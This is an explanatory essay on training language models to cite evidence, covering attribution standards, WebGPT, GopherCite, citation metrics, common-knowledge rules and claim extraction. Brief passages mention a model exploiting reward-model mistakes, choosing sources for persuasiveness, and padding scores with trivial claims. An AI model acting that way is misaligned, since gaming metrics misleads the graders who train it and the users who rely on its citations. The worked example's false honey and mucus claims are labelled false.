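# Which sources are reliable and which claims need a citation: criteria for training language models to cite evidence

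## Why models are trained to cite, and the judgments this leaves open

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of whatever it receives. It can answer questions in fluent prose, but it sometimes makes plausible statements that are false. Researchers call this error hallucination, and a reader who does not know the subject is unlikely to notice it. One remedy is to train the model to cite sources, usually web pages, so that the reader, or a person or another model grading the answer, can look up the cited passage.

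A claim is one statement in an answer that can be true or false and that someone can check separately from the rest. A citation links a claim to a passage or page offered as support. A passage supports a claim when someone who accepts the passage should also accept the claim. To train a model to cite well, somebody has to decide which statements count as claims, when a passage supports a claim, which sources deserve trust, and which claims don't need a source.

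### Checking a claim against a passage

Suppose a model writes that the New York subway opened in late 1904. A grader who checks this against the world has to search, weigh the results and decide when to stop, and a second grader may search differently and reach another verdict. If both graders instead get an encyclopedia passage that gives the opening year as 1904, they only have to decide whether the passage supports the claim. It does not, because it gives no time of year, and they can see that without knowing anything about subways. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) includes this example in its rater instructions for a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources.

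Under this standard, a statement s is attributable to a source passage P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". Statements in a conversation depend on earlier turns, so the rater has to restore the missing context. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old", the rater tests the claim that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The reply passes if the passage gives his birth date in February 1943 and the album's release in November 1968, though the rater has to do the subtraction. A reply whose meaning is still unclear in context fails before the rater sees any source. Once the rater has the passage, a reply also fails if it contains a single unsupported detail, such as the "late" in "late 1904".

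Rashkin and colleagues asked trained raters to apply the test to machine-written answers, news summaries and descriptions of tables, with five raters for each text. Pairs of raters agreed in 88 to 92% of cases on whether the source fully backed the text. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, was between 0.69 and 0.79. On a small sample, the raters agreed less often with two expert judges, in 78% of cases for answers and 86% for summaries. Many of the disagreements over answers were about names. For example, a passage might mention only "Adams" when the answer is about John Adams, and the experts were stricter about such gaps.

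*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used the same contrast to justify making a model cite. The truth of arbitrary claims is very hard to evaluate because they can be technical, subjective or vague, whereas comparing a claim with a set of sources is much easier. It is also easier to write an unambiguous procedure for that comparison, so labelers (people paid to judge answers for training or evaluation) agree more often. The model learns from their verdicts, so where labelers would disagree, it partly learns noise, and the developers need more data to average it out.

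The argument is convincing, but Nakano and colleagues report no agreement rates for labelers with and without references, so the size of the gain is unknown. The high agreement in the attribution study is consistent with their argument but does not test it, because those raters answered a yes-or-no question about one source rather than choosing between whole answers.

### How WebGPT works

OpenAI built WebGPT by further training its large language model GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions using a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a collection of posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". At each step, the model receives a written summary containing the question, the quotes it has collected, its past actions and the visible part of the current page. It replies with one command, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling or quoting. The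 summary is its only memory of earlier steps.

When the model issues a quote command and the text occurs on the page, the software stores the extract as a reference, together with the page's title and domain. Browsing ends when the model issues a stop command or reaches a limit on the number of actions or the total length of the references. The model then receives the question and its references and writes the answer.

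The team first trained the model to copy roughly 6,000 demonstrations, in which contractors used a graphical version of the same browser to research and answer questions. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes. Because copying alone is unlikely to make a model much better than the people it copies, the team also collected about 21,500 comparisons. In each comparison, a labeler saw two model-written answers to the same question, with their references, and judged which was better.

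The comparisons served to train a reward model: a model that learns to predict a judge's ratings and whose score then serves as the training signal. WebGPT's reward model takes in a question and an answer with its references, and returns a single number r. The gap between two such numbers gives the probability that a labeler would prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

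If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. During training, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the answer the labeler chose. The penalty is 0.31 if that probability was 73%, and 1.31 if it was 27%. A tie counts as half a preference for each answer. About 16,000 of the comparisons were used to train the final reward models, and the rest were used for evaluation.

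OpenAI used the resulting scores in two ways. The first, reinforcement learning, trains the answering model to produce higher-scoring answers. A penalty for diverging from the imitation-trained model discourages it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The second, best-of-n selection, draws n answers to a question and returns the one with the highest score, which requires no further training. With the largest model, labelers preferred the reinforcement-learned version to imitation alone 58% of the time, and preferred the best of 64 samples to imitation alone 68% of the time. Combining the two methods added little, so the main evaluations used imitation followed by selection.

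Labelers preferred the best system's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues give more weight to the comparison with demonstrators, because the Reddit comparison had several weaknesses. They had removed all references from the answers, so the labelers, who were newly hired and given minimal instructions, had to check unfamiliar claims with a search engine. Differences in style also made it easier to tell which answer came from the system, and many Reddit questions had attracted only a few low-effort answers.

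### What the labelers judged

Each comparison of two answers took about ten minutes. The labeler first read the question and could flag it if it made no sense. For each answer, the labeler rated the trustworthiness of the references it relied on, then marked every claim's level of support and relevance to the question. The labeler then compared the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of the information at each level of support, and on how coherent and easy to follow they were. Finally, the labeler rated overall usefulness on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", considering unsupported information first.

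Labelers did no research of their own. They counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge, meaning roughly that the intended readers already accept it and would not ask for support. This rule keeps the work manageable, but labelers must decide what "reliable" and "common knowledge" mean in each case. The rule also uses "supported" differently from the attribution standard, since common knowledge counts without a citation and a claim does not count merely because it follows from an unreliable page.

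The team trained the reward model only on the final rating, and merged "better" with "much better". They also tried having it predict some of the other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. For most of the project, every step except the final rating was optional in nine comparisons out of ten. A labeler's opinion that a website was untrustworthy could therefore affect training only by changing the final rating.

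Labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting a tie against a definite preference as half an agreement. (The 73% in the reward formula is unrelated.) Random choices between two answers would agree half the time, so the judgments were informative but quite noisy. Because these rates measure only the overall choice, they don't show whether labelers disagreed about a source, about what counts as common knowledge, or about which answer read better. Only 56 contractors supplied the demonstrations and comparisons, and the five most active supplied around half.

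In its announcement of WebGPT, OpenAI asked "What makes a source reliable?", which claims are "obvious enough to not require support", and what trade-off to make between factual accuracy and "other criteria such as coherence". It described these unresolved decisions as difficult judgment calls. OpenAI did not think that the model had picked up much of the nuance, since the model still made basic errors, but it expected such decisions to matter more as AI systems improve. It called for cross-disciplinary research to develop criteria that are "both practical and epistemically sound", meaning that people can apply them consistently in training and defend them as ways of finding out what is true. It also warned that a capable model could choose sources for how convincing they are.

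### Citation recall and citation precision

Once researchers have defined support, they can count how often a system's citations provide it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) used two measures in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citation recall is the share of statements needing support that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A system needs both, because one that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

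Take an answer with four statements and five citations.

| Statement | Its citations | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two, each sufficient alone | Yes |
| 2 | One, which covers only half the statement | No |
| 3 | Two, each covering half, together covering all of it | Yes |
| 4 | None | No |

Recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Precision is 4 out of 5, or 80%. The two citations on statement 3 each support only part of it, but they count in full because together they support the whole statement. For example, a sentence might say that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cite one page for each benefit. The single citation on statement 2 gets no credit. The combined score, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is 62%.

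The result depends on which statements need support. If statement 4 is excluded as common knowledge, recall rises to 2 out of 3, or 67%, even though the answer is unchanged. Liu and colleagues avoided having to decide what is common knowledge by counting every statement about the external world, even "The Pope is Catholic". Neither measure reflects how reliable the cited pages are.

In early 2023 they had human raters apply these measures to four commercial search engines that wrote answers with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Recall ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for perplexity.ai. Pairs of raters agreed more than 82% of the time on each kind of judgment.

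Human rating is slow and expensive, so Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, replaced the raters with a model that tests whether one text entails another. Their benchmark, ALCE, joins all the passages a statement cites and gives the statement full recall if the combined text entails it. When a statement is fully supported, a citation loses its precision credit if it does not support the statement alone and the other citations still support the statement without it.

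Developers can also use an automatic score to choose between answers. When Gao and colleagues drew four answers per question from ChatGPT and kept the one with the best citation recall, recall on one set of factual questions rose from 73.6 to 84.8. Some of that rise is expected because they used the same measure to select and score the answers, though human raters also found that such selection improved the citations. But the score for including correct short answers in the text barely changed, from 40.4 to 40.2.

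Citing has moved from research prototypes into products and general-purpose models. In March 2023, ChatGPT and Google's Bard still gave no in-line citations, although the four search engines did. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) obtained citations from two general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct, by prompting alone. On ALCE, their citations had 61 to 62% recall and 58 to 63% precision. A small add-on for a much smaller model, built to add citations to finished answers, reached a similar combined score with higher precision and lower recall. These models are old, and their scores are a poor guide to the assistants of 2026.

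### When a supported claim is false

The attribution standard deliberately does not measure truth. Rashkin and colleagues tell raters to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy, because that belongs to a separate evaluation, and they describe verification against a known source as a necessary but not sufficient step. An accurate paraphrase of a false page therefore meets the standard. WebGPT's developers give an example of the model quoting from unreliable sources. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it answered that a wish can come true by the power of thought.

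Problems can also arise when the page is accurate. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system built on a 280-billion-parameter language model. GopherCite passes the user's question to Google Search, reads the pages that come back and writes a short answer followed by a quotation, which the software can force to match the page word for word. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation supported it. The evidence had to be enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, and raters who knew that an answer was false were supposed to mark it unsupported.

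The developers trained the model much as WebGPT was trained. They had it imitate answers that raters had approved, trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs, and used the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning and to choose among samples. The best versions gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of the questions in a filtered set of factual queries and to 67% in a filtered set from ELI5. When the system replied "I don't know" to the roughly 30% of questions on which its answers scored lowest, the rates among the remaining answers rose above 90% for the factual queries and 80% for ELI5.

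TruthfulQA is a test made of questions that invite popular misconceptions and other false answers. Raters who saw GopherCite's answers to these questions with their quotations called 59.3% of them plausible and supported. When raters judged the same answers without the quotations, against the test's lists of correct and incorrect replies, only 22.2% were both truthful and informative. The underlying model without citations had scored 21.2%. GopherCite's answers were truthful less often than the underlying model's (22.4% against 31.0%) but informative more often (96.9% against 82.2%).

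When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that reports the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both pages are accurate, so a better rule for choosing sources would not have helped. The problem is that the answers present a slogan and a piece of fiction as facts. The "according to" test, applied strictly, should arguably reject them, since the Red Bull page attributes the wings to an advertisement. Menick and colleagues report that the raters' comments showed they were aware such claims were not true, and suspect that covering these cases better in the instructions and training data would reduce the problem.

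WebGPT did better on the same test, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues credit its incentive to prefer reliable sources, which came from Bing's filtering and from the instructions to labelers. GopherCite made no explicit attempt to screen out untrustworthy pages. The difference in scores suggests that attention to sources may help, but the two systems also differ in their underlying models and training, so we can't tell how much it contributes.

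Menick and colleagues also note that requiring a quotation makes some true answers hard to support. A system can easily find the Red Bull slogan to quote, but hardly anyone publishes a page denying that the drink makes wings grow. Articles do debunk the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, and GopherCite quoted one and answered correctly. Menick and colleagues' other example is the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher. A short quotation could support it only if somebody had happened to write it down; otherwise the evidence would be a list of every president's occupations. They suggest allowing a model to argue from common sense in such cases. WebGPT's labelers could already accept common knowledge without a reference, but they had to decide for themselves which claims qualified.

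## When a statement needs no citation

WebGPT's labelers could usually accept common knowledge without a citation, but for the comparison with Reddit answers, Nakano and colleagues told them to look up claims that "aren't obvious to you". That test depends on what one labeler happens to know rather than on what a community accepts. The labelers usually had at least an undergraduate degree, so a statement that seemed obvious to them could easily have been new to the person asking.

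Encyclopedia editors, university teachers and judges have written rules about which statements need no support, and several philosophers have explained why some statements can be accepted without it. Their reasons differ, so a rule made to save time at a trial, or to give scholars credit for their discoveries, may not suit a model that answers strangers' questions.

### Wikipedia's test of likely challenge

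Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that a reliable published source exist for everything in an article, but editors have to cite one in the text only for quotations, material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, and contentious matter about living or recently dead people. Any other sentence can go uncited as long as somebody could find a source for it. If a citation is due, the editor who added the sentence must supply it. Once that editor has offered a source in good faith, anyone who still wants to delete the sentence has to name a specific problem, such as the source not supporting it. Editors can mark a doubtful sentence with a "citation needed" tag, and researchers have used these tags to train classifiers.

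Wikipedia's *Likely to be challenged*, an explanatory essay and not a policy, defines "likely" as a chance above 50%. A writer should cite a source if experience suggests that somebody will probably delete, dispute or tag the statement in good faith.

That chance depends on how many people read the sentence. If each reader independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of challenging it, the chance that at least one of n readers does so is 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 10% for 100 readers and 63% for 1,000. Under the 50% test, the same sentence would need a citation on a page with 1,000 readers but not on one with 100. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, but the model may give thousands of people much the same sentence. Developers who borrowed the test would have to decide whether to count challenges to a single answer or to all the answers that contain it.

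Wikipedia's editors have argued for years about the exemption for obvious statements. The Signpost's *Yes, the sky is blue* (2022) reprints a 2007 essay called *You don't need to cite that the sky is blue*. The essay says that some editors demand citations because they dislike a statement, even though nobody needs to verify it. One editor wanted a source for the fact that most people have five digits on each hand. The essay also describes a hypothetical person who insists that the sky is aqua, produces spectrographic analyses, and demands equally good sources for "blue". It recommends replying that patently obvious statements need no verification, and warns against giving the aqua view more prominence just because it has sources.

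The same danger arises in training. Rewarding a model only for cited statements could teach it to favor a well-documented oddity over an obvious fact that nobody has documented.

The opposing essay, Wikipedia's *You do need to cite that the sky is blue*, is partly a list of exceptions. The sky is red on some evenings and almost never blue on other planets. Some colour-blind people may see it as green, and blind people cannot check its colour for themselves. In *On sources and content*, an editor, Uncle G, endorses a colleague's argument that an encyclopedia built on such common knowledge would contain errors. The colleague added that common knowledge is usually very easy to source.

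Most of these exceptions show that "the sky is blue" is too broad, which a citation would not fix. "On a clear day the sky looks blue to most people" avoids nearly all of them. But a writer who had to look for a source might well have found the narrower wording, and exempting the claim from citation loses that benefit.

Wikipedia's *Why most sentences should be cited* reports that the community rejected proposals to require a reference for every sentence except the obvious ones. It objects to putting a single reference at the end of a paragraph, because an editor must then search the page's history to find out which sentences the reference covers. A chatbot's user has no such history to search, so if a sentence in an otherwise well-cited answer has no citation, the user can't tell whether the model treated it as obvious or found nothing to support it.

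Some uncited sentences have a source that the reader can identify. Wikipedia's *Must I add a citation?* gives the plot of a novel as an example, since the novel is the source. Editors also don't need to repeat a citation when an article's introduction summarises facts that they cite further down. An automatic score that checked every statement about the world separately for a citation would penalise a model for leaving out the repeated citations.

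### Common knowledge in academic writing

Universities often teach the common-knowledge exemption in lessons on plagiarism, because a citation in a student's essay also credits whoever did the work. Nobody in particular deserves credit for the fact that Abraham Lincoln was a US president. The need to give credit explains some rules that the need to let readers check a claim does not. For example, York University's *What is Common Knowledge* (2013) advises students that they might cite the work in which someone coined a term, even if everyone in the field uses it. According to Harvard's *The Exception*, a student comparing speeches may quote John F. Kennedy's "Ask not what your country can do for you" without a citation, but a student who analyses his speech and quotes more of it must cite it so that readers can confirm the wording.

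The guides define common knowledge in incompatible ways. *What is common knowledge?*, from California State University San Marcos (CSUSM), repeats MIT's definition of it as information that the average educated person knows and accepts as reliable. Iowa State University's *Common Knowledge* defines it as information that anyone can easily prove from authoritative sources, whether or not the writer already knew it. Few educated people know the boiling point of ethanol (about 78 °C), but any chemistry handbook lists it, so a student would cite it under MIT's definition but not under Iowa State's.

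Whether a statement needs a citation also depends on the audience. *Citing Your Sources*, a teaching module, lists Bragg's law, which describes how crystals diffract X-rays, as shared knowledge within a discipline. It also asks students which audience would consider the ingredients of bread common knowledge. The University of British Columbia's *How to Cite Common Knowledge* suggests asking whether the clerk at the local grocery store would know the fact as well as a professor would. York University tells writers to consider whether their readers are certain or sceptical of a widely accepted statement.

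CSUSM's *Common Knowledge* acknowledges that common knowledge has no clear boundary and advises students to cite when they are unsure, because deleting a citation later is much easier than finding one. This advice suits a model that writes from pages it has just retrieved, since it already has the source, but a model that writes from memory would have to run a search for every doubtful statement.

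### Judicial notice

In US federal courts, Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge accept certain facts without formal proof, which lawyers call taking judicial notice. The fact must not be open to reasonable dispute, either because people in the court's territory generally know it or because the court can determine it accurately and readily from sources whose accuracy nobody can reasonably question. A fact can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. For example, everyone in a town may know that a certain street floods in spring, though no reference work records it. A court can also look up what day of the week 3 March 1987 was in a calendar, even though hardly anyone remembers.

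The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that testimony, cross-examination and rebuttal are the best way to settle disputes about what the parties did, but are unnecessary where no reasonable dispute exists. Notter (2025), in *Why Trial Lawyers Should Take Greater Notice of Rule 201*, calls the rule an underused shortcut. A party who asks in time can argue against judicial notice, even after the judge has taken it. In a civil case the jury must accept a noticed fact as conclusive, but in a criminal case the judge must tell jurors that they may reject it.

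A lawyer still has to point to a source for a fact that is easy to check. A judge must take judicial notice of a fact at a party's request only if the court has the necessary information, so in practice someone produces the calendar. In Iowa State's guide, being easy to check is a reason to leave the source out. The courts' approach seems better for a model with a search tool, because a fact that is easy to look up also takes little effort to cite.

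Courts also rely on many facts that nobody proves or formally notices. In an example the committee's notes borrow from the legal scholar Kenneth Davis, a witness to an accident mentions a "car", and everyone in the room assumes that it was an automobile, not a railroad car, and that it probably had an engine and four wheels. Davis estimated that every case involves hundreds or thousands of such facts. The notes also quote James Thayer, who wrote in 1898 that nobody can take a step in reasoning without assuming something unproved.

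Rule 201 covers only facts about the particular case, such as who did what and where. Judges have more freedom with the general facts they use to shape the law. In *Hawkins v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court kept a rule against spouses testifying against each other, partly because it thought such testimony would probably destroy almost any marriage. The committee said this was hardly indisputable, but agreed with Davis that the law could not develop if judges had to ignore every disputable fact. Most sentences in a chatbot's answer also make general claims, so applying Rule 201's two tests to them uses the tests for a purpose the committee did not have in mind.

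### Assertions that stand until someone challenges them

The philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), treats an assertion as a commitment. The speaker allows others to repeat the claim and rely on it, and must defend it if someone properly challenges it. Until then, listeners treat the speaker as entitled to many claims. Brandom's examples include the claims that there have been black dogs and that he has ten fingers. People can question these claims, but they also need a reason for doing so. A speaker who faces a proper challenge may justify the claim or refer the challenger to someone else who made it, which is roughly what a citation does.

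In *Problems of Knowledge* (2001), Michael Williams argues that people can be entitled to a belief by default, much as a defendant is presumed innocent until proven guilty. A challenger has to offer some evidence that the belief is false or that the person formed it in an unreliable way, not just repeat "How do you know?" Williams contrasts this with the view that people must have adequate grounds before they are entitled to believe anything. On that view every ground needs a further ground, so the justification has to go on forever, run in a circle or stop at an assumption.

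Wikipedia requires less of challengers. Editors who tag or delete an uncited sentence should state their concern, but whoever added the sentence still has to find a source, so the editor who prefers "aqua" can create a lot of work for others.

It is doubtful whether a language model should have the same default as a person. Williams accepts unreliable methods as grounds for a challenge, and models' known tendency to hallucinate is evidence that their methods are unreliable. On this reading, everything a model states from memory is already under challenge, and the model should cite sources for nearly all of it. A more moderate reading limits the challenge to subjects on which the model often errs. A developer could then exempt basic arithmetic or the names of capital cities if tests showed very few errors there.

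Ludwig Wittgenstein gives a different reason for leaving some statements without a citation. In *On Certainty*, published posthumously in 1969, he observes that in normal circumstances his having two hands is as certain as any evidence he could offer for it. He adds that people can doubt and test some propositions only because they hold others fixed, as a door can turn only if its hinges stay in place. This explains why a citation for the number of fingers on a hand seems absurd, because an anatomy page is no more certain than what readers can see on their own hands.

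Very few statements in a useful answer are this certain, though. Claims about doses, dates and causes of disease are less certain than a good source for them. What people treat as certain can also change. One of Wittgenstein's examples in *On Certainty* was the belief that nobody could get to the moon, but astronauts landed there in 1969, the year the book was published.

A footnote on "people have five digits on each hand" could make readers suspect that the claim is controversial. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) that people in a conversation expect each other to give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. They also expect a speaker to have adequate evidence for a statement, though the speaker need not recite it. In one of Grice's examples, a listener wants to know only whether something is true, and the speaker says that it is, that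 it is certain, and what the evidence is. The listener may then suspect that the matter is controversial. Footnotes would probably raise less suspicion if readers became used to seeing a citation after every sentence.

### Where the exemptions break down

Whether a statement is obvious depends on the audience, and each rule relies on a different one. Wikipedia's writers predict what other editors will dispute, students think of their readers, and judges ask what people in their territory know. In one Illinois case from the committee's notes, the court refused to take judicial notice that 7956 South Chicago Avenue was in Chicago. It later accepted that witnesses testifying in Chicago leave out the city's name when they give a local address. A Chicago resident would have found both obvious. Under Brandom's and Williams's approach, the speaker doesn't have to guess in advance what is obvious,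 because the listener can object. But people who know little about a subject seldom have grounds to object.

Tests for common knowledge that rely on what people believe are weakest when a claim is widely believed but false. A shared misconception is "generally known" in the loose sense, and hardly anyone will challenge it. UBC's guide warns students about this, using a popular but mistaken explanation of why the sky is blue. Testing whether a fact can be readily checked works better, but only if somebody actually checks it. A model that has learned a misconception from its training data may not search for evidence, and a labeler who shares the misconception will accept it as common knowledge.

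**Obvious but harmful if wrong.** Some rules are stricter when an error could do more harm. Wikipedia's editors should immediately remove unsourced contentious statements about living people, and an exceptional claim needs several high-quality sources. The policy also urges special care with sources on medicine, but it does not list medical statements among those that always need a citation in the text. Criminal juries may reject a fact that the judge has accepted without proof. Williams lists the consequences of being wrong among the things that can raise the standard of justification. The academic guides don't adjust for this, perhaps because a student's mistake about a well-known fact rarely hurts anyone.

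A model can learn about its reader only from the question and any earlier messages, whereas a teacher knows the class and a judge can hear the parties object. Someone who asks about diffraction angles probably knows what a crystal is, but the model can tell little from the messages about what that person would doubt.

Wikipedia distinguishes between having a source and displaying it, and applying the same distinction to language models could be a partial solution. A developer could train the model to have evidence for every checkable claim, show only some of the citations, and provide the rest when the user asks. Labelers would see all the evidence. Users would still have to doubt a claim enough to ask for its source, so this would do little about popular misconceptions.

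### One health answer under each rule

Suppose a parent writes that their ten-month-old daughter has a cold and a cough, and asks what to do. A model gives the six-sentence answer in the table. Sentences 3 and 4 are false. The other columns give judgments about whether people applying the rules would probably require a citation for each sentence.

| Sentence | Wikipedia's 50% test | Known to the average educated person | Rule 201's two grounds |
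|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Babies often catch colds. | No | No | No, generally known |
| 2. Viruses cause colds, so antibiotics will not cure hers. | Unclear | Probably not | No, readily checkable |
| 3. If her mucus turns green, she has a bacterial infection. | Unclear | Perhaps not | Yes |
| 4. A little honey is a safe way to soothe her cough. | Unclear | Perhaps not | Yes |
| 5. Most children's colds clear up within two weeks. | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
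| 6. If she struggles to breathe, get emergency help. | No | No | No, generally known |

Sentence 1 needs no citation under any of the rules, and on Grice's account a citation might make the parent wonder what was in dispute. But the sentence does not stand fast in Wittgenstein's sense, because a survey of infant illness would be better evidence for it than anyone's impression. The model has no reason to state the propositions that do stand fast here, such as that the baby has a body and needs air.

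A medical student would find sentence 2 routine, but a parent who once got antibiotics for a cold might well dispute it, so the result of Wikipedia's test depends on the reader. Any good medical reference settles the question, so the sentence meets Rule 201's criterion that a fact can be readily checked.

Mucus often turns green during an ordinary viral cold, so sentence 3 is a misconception that could send the parent looking for unnecessary antibiotics. Many educated people believe it, so a labeler or judge who relied on familiarity or general knowledge alone could wrongly exempt it from citation. A medical reference would reveal the error, and the "Yes" in the table depends on somebody checking one.

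Sentence 4 is much more dangerous because honey can contain spores that cause infant botulism, a rare but serious illness. Doctors advise against giving honey to babies under one. The sentence sounds familiar because parents do give honey to older children with coughs. A citation may not help if it leads to a page about coughs in children that does not mention age. The labeler has to notice that such a page does not support a claim about a ten-month-old.

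Sentence 5 gives a rough figure that most people could not confirm from memory. A reference work would probably contain a similar figure, but the exact number depends on what counts as recovery, so a judge might hesitate to call it indisputable. Sentence 6 is advice based on the claim that trouble breathing can be an emergency for a baby. Almost everyone accepts this claim, although an error about it could be fatal.

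If assertions stand by default, none of the six sentences needs a citation until the parent has a reason to doubt it. A parent who has never heard of infant botulism has no reason to question sentence 4, yet needs the correction far more than a parent who has heard of it and will challenge the sentence. The developer is better placed to challenge it, because the developer can find out before release how often the model gives wrong advice about infants.

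### Weighing errors against the cost of a citation

A simple cost-benefit rule can take both doubt and harm into account. The rule and all the numbers below are illustrations, not an established standard or measured values. Let e be the chance that a statement is false, h the harm if the reader relies on it when it is false, k the chance that a citation leads someone to check and discover the error, and c the cost of providing the citation. The cost includes the search, the space on the page and the reader's attention. The model should cite when

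e × h × k > c

The writer does not know which statements are false, so e must be the model's error rate on statements of that kind. The table uses the same units for harm and the burden of citing, and each citation adds a burden of 1.

| Sentence | e | h | k for a parent | e × h × k for a parent | e × h × k if a grader always checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Babies and colds | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
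| 2. Antibiotics | 0.02 | 300 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 3. Green mucus | 0.2 | 300 | 0.1 | 6 | 60 |
| 4. Honey | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 5. Two weeks | 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 6. Emergency help | 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 |

For the parent, only sentences 3 and 4 score above 1. A test based on familiarity would probably have missed both. Students and Wikipedia editors would add a citation to sentence 5, but it falls below the threshold because a mistake of a few days does little harm.

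Sentence 6 has a low value for a different reason: a parent whose baby is struggling to breathe will not stop to read a web page. Despite the low value, somebody has to check the statement before the parent sees it.

If a grader reads every cited passage during training and always recognises an error, k is 1, and every sentence except the first is worth supporting. A grader's time costs more than a parent's glance, so supporting sentence 5 might again not be worthwhile, but sentences 3, 4 and 6 would still be worth supporting by a wide margin. This is a reason to require more support in training than the model displays to users.

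The rule also assumes that an unread citation does no harm. Nakano and colleagues warn that citations make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much. Suppose that a citation increases the expected harm of a false statement by a fraction b among readers who do not check it. The benefit then falls from e × h × k to

e × h × (k − b(1 − k))

If one reader in ten checks, then once b exceeds about 0.11, a citation on a false statement does more harm to the nine readers who trust it than it prevents for the one who checks. Nakano and colleagues don't estimate b, which probably varies with the reader and with whether the cited page looks like one an expert would use.

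## Sorting claims automatically into those that need support and those that do not

A person can weigh the drawbacks of a citation against the harm of an error for six sentences about a baby's cold, but training a model involves many thousands of answers, so developers need software to do at least part of the sorting. The software usually splits an answer into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, discards claims that nobody could check, and decides which of the rest need a citation.

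### Splitting answers into claims

Suppose a user asks about the astronaut Michael Collins, and the answer includes this sentence: "He piloted the command module on Apollo 11 in 1969, which must have been a lonely job, and later ran a museum in Washington." The table shows the four steps applied to this sentence.

| Part of the sentence | Rewritten to stand alone | Can someone check it? | Does it need a citation? |
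|---|---|---|---|
| He piloted the command module | The American astronaut Michael Collins piloted the command module on Apollo 11 in 1969. | Yes | Perhaps not, for a reader who follows spaceflight |
| It must have been a lonely job | (dropped) | No, it is an opinion | No |
| He later ran a museum | The American astronaut Michael Collins ran a museum in Washington, D.C., after Apollo 11. | Yes | Yes |

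Rewriting matters because the person or model checking a claim may not see the rest of the answer. Without the word "astronaut", "Michael Collins" could mean the Irish revolutionary, and "Washington" on its own could mean the state. A checker who picks the wrong meaning may mark a true claim as false.

FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, is an early and influential tool of this kind. It uses a language model to break each sentence into short statements that each contain one piece of information, then checks each statement against Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. FActScore would probably split the first part of the Collins sentence further, into statements about the command module, the mission and the year. Min and colleagues tested it on biographies, in which nearly every sentence states a checkable fact, and it has no separate step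 for removing opinions. The remark about a lonely job could therefore be checked too, and would lower the score if Wikipedia did not support it.

VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapts the method to answers that mix verifiable claims with opinions, advice and hypothetical statements, and extracts only the verifiable claims. It keeps the time and place that identify an event, so the claim about Apollo 11 would stay whole, including its date. The extracting model also receives the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace "he" with a name. VeriScore then checks the claims against web search results.

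Claimify, a tool presented in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), adds a check for ambiguity. It removes the uncheckable parts of a sentence, looks for wording with more than one possible meaning, and then splits what is left into claims. If the rest of the answer shows that "Washington" means the city, Claimify can write that into the claim. If the meaning is still unclear, it marks the sentence as ambiguous. In its developers' tests, the original text entailed 99% of the claims that Claimify extracted, which tied with one other method for the best result. Claimify also did best at capturing the checkable content of a sentence and was least likely to leave out context that would change the verdict on a claim.

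Setting ambiguous sentences aside keeps a fact-checker from wasting time on the wrong claim, but excluding them from the score in training could let a model avoid penalties for doubtful statements by wording them vaguely. Under the attribution standard of Rashkin and colleagues, an unclear reply fails before the rater looks at any source, and that rule seems safer for training.

### How trivial claims raise a score

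A claim can pass all these filters and still be uninformative. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could earn a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times.

Splitting can have a similar effect by accident. A splitter given the statement that Collins was the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969 might also extract that he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11, that he was a command module pilot, and that he was a pilot, all of which follow from the full statement. If the answer also contains one false claim, counting all four versions gives a score of 4 out of 5, or 80%, whereas counting the fact once gives 1 out of 2, or 50%.

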